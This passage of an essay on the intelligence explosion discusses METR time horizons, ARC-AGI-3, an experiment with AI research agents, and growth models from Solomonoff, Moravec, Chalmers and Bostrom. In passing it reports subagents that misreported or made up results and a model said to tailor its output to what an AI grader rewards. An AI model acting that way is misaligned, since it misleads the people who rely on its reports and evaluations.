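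*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and β determines how steeply success falls off. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours should succeed at 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour ones. The horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

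By May 2026, METR's test could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks around that length, including some that the model fails. The set it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, its estimated 50 per cent point falls beyond the range of the data, and a few lucky runs or faulty tasks can move the estimate by many hours.

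The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them could lower the horizons of the best models by about 30 per cent, with a plausible range of zero to 60 per cent.

METR addressed part of the problem on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update based on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

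A model with a week-long horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR says its human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because the people it paid knew little about each project beforehand. Someone who had worked on the project for years would often be much faster. The tasks in the earlier set also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields.

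### Learning something new

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, argued in 2019 that testers should stop measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, an engineer can give a machine almost any single skill, such as chess, without making it better at learning others. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to become skilled at tasks that are new to it. Suppose two analysts become equally good at spotting errors in a new hospital's records, but one needed ten examples and the other ten thousand. By Chollet's measure, the first is more intelligent. A fair test must therefore account for how much each analyst already knew and how much each practised.

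His benchmarks, the ARC-AGI series, put this idea into practice. The foundation that runs them, ARC Prize, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions by those who completed a level as the human baseline, so models are compared with ordinary people rather than experts. When the benchmark came out in March, ARC Prize believed it was the only test of general agentic intelligence on which models were still far from a perfect score.

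Six months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly had one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, where it could use memory features that OpenAI had built for it. These preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed long histories. Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning setting at "none".

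Only the Standard result allows a fair comparison with other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. But the higher figure is arguably more relevant to step 1, which concerns what a machine can do. An engineer is free to give the machine a good memory, and people also remember what they have just done.

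In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. The result is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what was in their training data. But the action count leaves out Astra's training before the game, which Chollet's measure would include. A model that has processed trillions of words has had far more practice of some kinds than any person. An employer may not care about this, since a hospital would benefit from an analyst who learned its records quickly, however much earlier training she had needed.

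At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on it as the model with which AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can test what an action does, but a statistician can't withdraw a drug from last year's patients to see who would have died, and her records contain chance variation and clerical errors.

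FrontierMath, a benchmark by Epoch AI, consists of new mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 98 per cent of the second version of Tier 4. Few mathematicians could do that, since the problems come from many specialities and solving one may require finding a method that the question doesn't hint at. Machines have therefore probably surpassed individual experts on problems of this kind. But someone has already checked that each problem has an answer and that everything in its statement is true, and checking those two things is much of a statistician's work.

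### Giving agents a real research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the less tidy parts of research. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

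One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was a data analysis problem. TabPFN is a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, and the agent had to design a detector that would warn when new data no longer resembled the old. A hospital might need one if a change in how it recorded diagnoses made its prediction software unreliable without anyone noticing.

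Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

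The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The one working on TabPFN discarded six approaches in fourteen hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it was trying to build could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called this "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt will fail. Both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

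The logs also show that the agents caught errors in individual results but did not act on signs that the whole project was going badly. On five occasions a subagent, a helper that the main agent had started, misreported or made up a result, and the main agent caught it every time. When a late experiment seemed to overturn the TabPFN finding, the agent checked its statistics and found a mistake. The agents also regularly sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one in some fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they had most of the week left and could have started again.

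Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software to check whether their software had held the agents back. Most of the same failures recurred. The new agent improved on the earlier ones by finding a dataset in which a real shift had occurred. It also used up its entire budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on their studies, while the agents had six days, so the experiment can't show how a skilled person would have done in the same time. The team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It published the reviews and the detailed logs for the persona question so that others can check its interpretation, but withheld the logs for the TabPFN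 question because the original paper was not yet public. Stronger models have since come out. The experiment is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 fell short of expert researchers, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

### Work without a clean check

The way companies train models helps explain why the scores are highest where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which a proof checker or a set of software tests can provide within seconds, millions of times over. For the drug question, there may be no such signal for years, until somebody runs a large clinical trial, and there may never be one.

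Part of the gap comes from how testers score the work. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be code nobody would want to use. Replacing the human judge with an AI model creates a different problem, since an agent may learn to tailor its work to the judge. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of the successor that OpenAI released in November. He found the new model brilliant at very hard problems, bad at working out what the user wanted, and good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one user's impression, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

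METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result bears directly on step 1, because a researcher designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth finding out and what observation would settle it. Most benchmarks leave out this part of data analysis.

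Models also seem to perform worse inside AI companies than on benchmarks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that testers favour clear-cut tasks because they can score them. He estimates that models reach 80 per cent reliability only on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. The company and METR times are also not quite comparable, because an employee who knows a project may need far less time for a task than METR's outsiders would.

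On this evidence, machines have not yet reached step 1. They do better than experts at several parts of data analysis, and the engineering that agents did in the Kirgis experiment would have taken a capable person days. But they are still poor at judging whether a question, a set of data or a whole approach is any good. They may not be far off, because the AI reviewers in that experiment recognised many of the faults that the agents failed to correct. If such reviewers are reliable, companies could use their verdicts as the missing training signal. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

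## What faster analysis can and cannot achieve

Suppose that machines reach step 1, so that one of them can tell from the hospital records whether the drug works, and can do this as well as a good statistician. According to step 2, machines will then do such work faster than people, with many copies running at once. This is easy to believe, since engineers have been making computers faster for eighty years. But it is unclear how much the extra speed would achieve, because even a statistician who did a month's work in a minute would still have to wait for data from new patients.

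### Inside and outside a speed explosion

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter asks who would notice if computers became faster without limit. He imagines a society of human-like minds that run as software in a simulated world. He calls these minds insiders and the ordinary people who watch them outsiders.

If all extra computing power goes into running the whole simulation faster, the insiders notice no change in their own world, because their clocks and neighbours speed up as much as their thoughts. If they can see the real world, the outsiders appear to move more and more slowly, but not to become less intelligent. If computing power rose to infinity at a definite date, the insiders could live through an endless future before that date.

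At first the outsiders could record what happened inside and play it back in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recorders would fail to keep up, and the outsiders could measure only crude statistical properties. Insiders would also have good reason to compress their data to save memory, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Hutter doubts that the outsiders would still recognise what they saw as intelligence. Neither group would have witnessed an explosion of intelligence, even though computing power had exploded.

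The extra power could instead go into adding more insiders, each of whom would think no better than before. The society might produce more inventions per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

He also considers speeding up a thinker while its surroundings stay the same, the case closest to step 2. The thinker can then reflect longer on each observation, but it gets fewer observations per hour of thought. A machine that ran a thousand times faster than a person would have the equivalent of almost three years to think between one day's hospital admissions and the next. It could examine the old records in every way it could think of, but it would eventually have little left to learn from them.

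On some tasks, extra speed eventually stops helping. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a faster player can't do better than that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no computer could search far enough to find it, so extra computing power still helps. Hutter thinks intelligence in general may have an upper limit too, though he doubts people are close to it.

He considers an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms. Many researchers now disagree. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on an explosion driven by software alone, because a company can start using a better program almost immediately, while better hardware takes years to manufacture and install.

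### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

Chalmers traces the argument for a speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI. In Yudkowsky's later series of ever shorter doublings, the designers think faster and faster. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counts researchers instead. His model describes how many artificial computer scientists a steady budget can buy as computers get cheaper. It has two equations:

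d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and it equals 1 at the start, when people do all the work. The computing power a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1, and *R* is the rate of spending on machines. In the first equation, the community grows faster when spending is higher or computers are cheaper. In the second, the percentage rate at which computers get cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. In 1985 the cost of computing halved about every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Once the machines match the human community, *c* is 2 and the cost halves every two years.

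With *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. Solomonoff calculated that *c* would then become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the money it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long because the loop produces most of the growth in *c*.

Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite, because such infinities in science usually mean that the equations are ceasing to be valid. But he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. He considered the critical assumption to be that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so until then only because radically new technologies had replaced vacuum tubes and then transistors. He said there was only faith, based on past performance,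 that more such technologies would be discovered.

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked at how knowledge turns into speed. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, lets *W* stand for the world's knowledge and *V* for computer speed, and supposes at first that *V* = e^*W*, so that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate of 1, speed grows exponentially, as it did for decades. If computers add knowledge too, in proportion to their speed, then

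d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*, which gives *V* = 1/(e^−*t* − 1)

with *t* negative and rising towards zero. Long before zero this looks like ordinary exponential growth, but at zero the speed is infinite. Computers contribute as much as people when *V* = 1, and that happens exactly one of the old doubling times before the end. If speed used to double every two years, only two years would remain.

Moravec called the assumption that speed grows exponentially with knowledge (*V* = e^*W*) "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent inventions, such as a sorting method that halves the work and a chip design that doubles the work done per second, which together give a fourfold gain. But many inventions make earlier ones obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, and was surprised by how weak a link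 still produced an infinity. Speed that grows as the square of knowledge is enough, though speed merely proportional to knowledge is not. Moravec (2003) later showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that a quantity whose growth is proportional to any power of itself above 1 becomes infinite in a finite time, though at a power of 1.01 this takes a hundred times as long as at a power of 2.

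Models of this kind produce infinite growth so easily that we can infer little about real computers from it. Sandberg (2009) reviews many of them in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and concludes that their equations generally give very rapid or infinite growth. The difficulty is finding a model that corresponds closely to reality.

The 27th doubling in Yudkowsky's series would take less than a second, too little time to design, manufacture and switch on the new chips. Even the design work might not speed up in proportion to the computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that the engineers could not copy the technology. He doubts that chips would then improve ten times as fast.

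Physical limits would also end the series, though much later. Sandberg cites a bound on how much information an object can hold, which is about 10⁴³ bits for an object of one kilogram and one metre. The largest hard drives weigh a little less than a kilogram and hold a few hundred trillion bits, so storage could double more than ninety times before reaching the bound. Expansion into space is limited too, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume a civilisation can reach therefore grows only as the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth. These limits rule out infinite growth, but they would allow computing power to rise far more than step 4 needs.

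### A dog that thinks very fast

Computing power might grow enormously without producing insight. Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of canine life would add up to any human insight. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh uses the same example to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who expected machines to surpass human intelligence within a few decades, notes that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubts that a faster processor can replace these.

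Vinge thought speed could still be useful. In the same essay, he describes a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does. A week for the guards would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He called a mind that is merely faster than a human's "weakly superhuman", to distinguish it from one that thinks in ways people can't. Speed might therefore help a mind that is already capable, like the prisoner's, even though it may not turn a lesser mind, like the dog's, into a greater one.

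So the force of the objection depends on whether the machine that engineers speed up has reached step 1. If it has, it can already check whether doctors gave the drug mostly to the sickest patients, and speed lets it check in a thousand hospitals. If it hasn't, speed may only multiply its mistakes. The agents whose papers Kirgis and colleagues rejected had time left over. If they and their experiments had run a thousand times faster, they would have produced the same papers in about nine minutes instead of six days.

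Walsh's point about experience is weaker for software than for people. Training a large model takes months, but it covers more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and it only has to happen once. Solomonoff observed that the first very intelligent machine may be expensive to train, but engineers can cheaply copy what it has learned into the next one. A hospital that wants a second experienced statistician has to find another person who has spent years learning the job.

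### More attempts, longer searches and parallel work

The simplest way to use speed is to make more attempts. A method that solves a problem one time in a hundred will succeed at least once in 300 independent attempts about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works well where a program can discard the failures, but for the drug question 300 attempts would only produce 300 estimates to choose from. Copies of one model also tend to make the same errors, so their attempts are not independent. Repetition does not help if the chance of success is zero, as it presumably is for the dog.

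Speed also allows longer searches. Hutter points out that many AI programs give better answers when they have more computing power, so there is no sharp line between speed and intelligence. But the gains can be small. A chess player usually has about thirty legal moves, so a program that examined every line of play would need roughly a thousand times more computing power to look two moves further ahead. Good programs skip most lines, but the computing power they need still grows exponentially as they look further ahead. A chart on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows the ratings of chess programs rising in a nearly straight line over more than thirty years while their computing power grew exponentially.

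The straight line partly reflects how chess ratings work. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to score 64 per cent against an opponent, and every additional 400 points multiplies the player's odds by ten. As a player's rating rises steadily, their odds against any fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. The progress may seem slow if measured by rating, but not if measured by who wins.

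AI systems can be copied, so many can work in parallel. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became as good as expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. To show how much this might matter, the paper argues that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that ten times more researchers would speed progress up by as much. If the first thousand take the most promising ideas, the next nine thousand have to work on worse ones, and as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, they may also duplicate one another's work.

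Solomonoff suspected the opposite. In an afterthought to his essay, he argued that two scientists who communicate well achieve more than twice as much as one, and that the parts of one large machine could share their thoughts far more completely than two people can by talking. He said it was better to have two experts in the same head than in the same room. But present AI agents mostly work together by exchanging messages, so for now their communication is closer to that of two people talking.

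A very large group of ordinary experts is not automatically a superintelligence either. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community from his definition. They can do things that no individual can, but they do worse than a single brain in many areas, and nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

Speed may matter most because it shortens the time from one improved system to the next. Chalmers gives the example of machines that, in two years of their own time, can each design a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. At constant speed, ten such generations would take twenty years. If speed doubled with each generation, they would take less than four, and the tenth successor would be about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first machine, if intelligence can be measured in this way. Greater speed only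 brings these gains sooner, and the machines must still be able to design more intelligent successors.

### Work that cannot be hurried

Few projects consist only of thinking. If one part of a project gets faster and the rest does not, the slow part soon takes up most of the time. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967, and Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies it to people working with AI. If a share *p* of the work runs *N* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

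*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and a machine can do 90 days' worth of it a thousand times faster. Those 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the other ten days remain, so the project takes 10.09 days, which is about 9.9 times faster. An infinitely fast machine would make the project only 10 times faster.

Liang sees the slow part as the share of decisions that need human judgement because the machine can't guess what people want. As long as this share is above zero, doubling the size of a task roughly doubles the human effort, however good the machine is at the rest. Human effort stops growing with the task only when the machine can do everything. Liang thinks this sharp change is the prediction most likely to be wrong, because a machine that learned what people want during a task would need less and less guidance.

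Amdahl's formula describes an extreme case, in which plenty of one kind of work cannot make up for a shortage of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for some substitution. Researchers with unlimited computing power might, for instance, run thousands of cheap simulations and so need fewer decisions from an experienced colleague. The paper proves that if machines can do a share α of research tasks, unlimited computing power can raise research capacity by at most a factor of

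1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well one task can substitute for another. At σ = 0 and α = 0.9 the maximum is 10, as in Amdahl's formula, but at σ = 0.5 it is 100. If machines take over 99 per cent of the tasks, these figures rise to 100 and 10,000. The bottleneck therefore limits a runaway only while people keep a substantial share of the work.

Some of the remaining work would be slow even if machines did all of it. In Liang's example, an AI designs a perfect drug within seconds, but the clinical trials still take years. Researchers have to wait five years to find out how many patients are alive five years after treatment. A fast analyst could choose a better trial, or find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, but somebody would first have to confirm that it does.

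AI research has similar but shorter waits. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. A company can avoid some of this delay by improving a model it has already trained or by finding methods that need less training, but the researchers say it is unclear how much time this can save.

A laboratory can do several things at once while it waits. Under Gustafson's law, which Liang mentions as a counterpoint to Amdahl, people use faster computers to do more work in the same time. A thousand trials can run side by side if there are enough patients and money, and a thousand answers after five years are worth much more than one. But running experiments side by side doesn't help when each depends on the result of the one before.

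### How far ahead a faster mind could see

Some questions about the future resist even unlimited analysis, because the answer depends on details that nobody can measure finely enough. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. If errors double every *d* days, the forecast fails after

*T* = *d* × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

If errors in a forecast double every two days, a superintelligence that builds instruments a thousand times more precise than today's would keep the forecast useful for about 20 days longer, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Instruments a million times more precise would add about 40 days, and adding a whole year would require instruments about 10⁵⁵ times more precise. Faster analysis of the same data would help only if the forecasters had lacked the computing power to use the data fully or had been using a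 poor model.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, uses such results to argue that superintelligent machines might be only minimally better than people, if at all. It treats predicting the future and planning for it as the main purpose of thinking. Its first example is a rule that squares a number each second and subtracts 1.9. If the number is a position in metres and the starting measurement is off by one ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast holds for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more precise extends this to 74 seconds. For three bodies moving under one another's gravity, improving the precision from one ten-billionth of a metre to the smallest length that physics allows makes the forecast last 5.6 times as long.

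The prospects may be even worse for real weather. The paper cites meteorologists who conclude that local forecasts will never reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however good the data are. Errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, so each improvement in the instruments extends the forecast by less time than the last.

The paper also reports an experiment in which the chess program Stockfish searched 100 positions to various depths. Its choices were compared with the best moves from a search of about 17 billion positions. Stockfish was just as likely to choose the best move after examining about 8 million positions as after a billion. But the best moves also came from Stockfish, so the test can't detect moves that a better kind of player would find. The paper mentions that AlphaZero, a program built on a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match while examining far fewer positions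 per second. AlphaZero won by judging positions better, which suggests that a limit on search doesn't limit intelligence.

The chaos results are sound, but they limit only exact forecasts of particular systems. A machine could still become better at estimating averages, such as a drug's average effect. Planning well also doesn't always require a long forecast. A driver can't predict every gust of wind on a journey but still arrives, because she keeps correcting the steering.

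A small advantage in prediction can have large effects. According to the paper, a machine that could predict the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals could dominate trading, and a chess player who found a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

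## Whether better machines would keep building better ones

Speed can produce an intelligence explosion only if each machine in a series can design a better one. I. J. Good thought this followed from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers broke the inference into separate premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument fails.

### From AI to AI+ and AI++

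Chalmers uses three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

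He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and wrote a scathing report for IEET, a technology think tank. He complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that without a classification of defeaters, the argument amounts to the claim that something is true unless something else makes it false. Chalmers largely answers both complaints in the published paper, where he defines the levels and restricts what counts as a defeater. Machines' inability to design better machines would refute his argument, but a ban on using that ability would not.

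Pigliucci also doubted that anyone could measure intelligence well enough to tell AI from AI+. This objection is harder to answer, because nobody has a scale for comparing the gap between a mouse and a person with the gap between a person and a machine. Chalmers concedes that growth can look explosive on one scale and slow on another, such as a logarithmic one. He asks only for a scale that roughly agrees with ordinary judgements of intelligence.

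Chalmers's second premise, the extension premise, requires engineers to create the first AI by an extendible method, which is one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible in this sense. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. The emulation argument, his main reason for believing that AI is possible, therefore doesn't establish that AI+ would follow. He replies that emulated researchers could work faster and help find another method.

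Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Walsh objects that learning algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task and that better ones have been hard to find. But he also says that larger datasets and larger networks produced most of the recent gains, and enlarging those is a way to extend the method. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that human intelligence is the highest possible, or the highest that people can build, though an opponent could still maintain either.

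### The proportionality thesis

The third premise, the amplification premise, restates Good's argument. If the first AI+, called AI₁, is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers and proportionally better at design, it can build an AI₂ that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. AI₂ can then build AI₃, and so on. At this rate, intelligence is more than 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. The series only has to continue long enough to reach AI++.

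The argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains in intelligence instead halved with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, however many generations there were.

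A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument that shows why the thesis needs support. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Chalmers replies that we may not be able to train a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. The limits of the human brain might also stop the process. Machine design may be different, but the form of Good's argument doesn't establish that.

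Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly, saying that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Turing from an average person, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still to be made. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold over many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that intelligence and design ability rise together. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

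Chalmers can avoid part of this objection because his argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It works for any ability if people can build a machine that has more of it than they do, and if having more of it makes a machine proportionally better at building others that have it. Programming or AI research might be such an ability. This version is easier to test, but it leaves open which other abilities would improve. Runaway improvement in programming would be of little use to a hospital if the machines became no better at judging whether a drug works. Chalmers expects enough abilities to rise together, partly because an excellent programmer could build separate systems for other tasks. So far, models have improved much more at solving problems with checkable answers than at choosing good questions.

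Chalmers wrote in his reply to his commentators that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on it.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Nick Bostrom gives a more flexible account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It doesn't require each gain to be proportional to the last:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

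Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If machines do the design work, their effort rises with their intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead halves whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity at a definite date.

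In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite after 18. Moravec's equation gives the same figures if machines start at the human level and computing power had previously doubled every 18 months.

Bostrom bases the assumption of falling recalcitrance on the history of computing. In an earlier version of the same paper, Thorstad (2022) quotes Bostrom's supposition that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. The same effort then adds twice as much capacity in each period as in the one before, so each unit of capacity must be getting easier to add.

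Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

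For computer chips, Thorstad cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping to that pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so the effort had to double roughly every ten years.

Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance rose depends on the unit of measurement. Bostrom asks how much effort it takes to add one unit of capacity, while Bloom's figure measures the effort needed to double it. At the pace of Moore's law, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. If effort rose only eighteen-fold, adding one transistor to a chip took about 165,000 times less effort in 2014 than in 1971. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense therefore fell enormously, though not quite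 as fast as he assumed. If intelligence were equal to transistor count, and design effort rose in proportion to intelligence, growth at these rates would still lead to a runaway increase in intelligence.

Thorstad's other objection, that intelligence is not proportional to hardware, is therefore more important. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds hard to believe. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponentially more computing power brought only steady gains. If each doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, the eighteen-fold rise in effort does mean recalcitrance rose.

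But steady gains on one scale can be exponential on another. For example, when a player's chess rating rises steadily, the odds of winning against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. For step 4, the relevant measure is how much AI research a system can do, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings show. The computing comparison also leaves out gains from better software.

Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly improve the first brain emulations, or train a machine on everything in a large library. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might suffice, or that a machine might reach a level of general reasoning at which it could rapidly improve itself. Thorstad says that both are possible but that Bostrom gives no evidence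 for either.

Thorstad thinks good ideas would run out for machines too, because the scarcity is a feature of the problem. He makes a small exception for the growing amount people must learn before they can contribute to a science, since machines can store that knowledge more easily. Even as ideas become scarcer, a growing number of researchers can still find more of them. The chip industry kept up its pace because companies supplied more money and researchers from outside the process. In an explosion, the machines' own improvements would have to increase research faster than the ideas ran out. If they could do this only for a while, the explosion would later fade, and if they couldn't do it even at the beginning, there would be no explosion.

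### Evidence from human evolution

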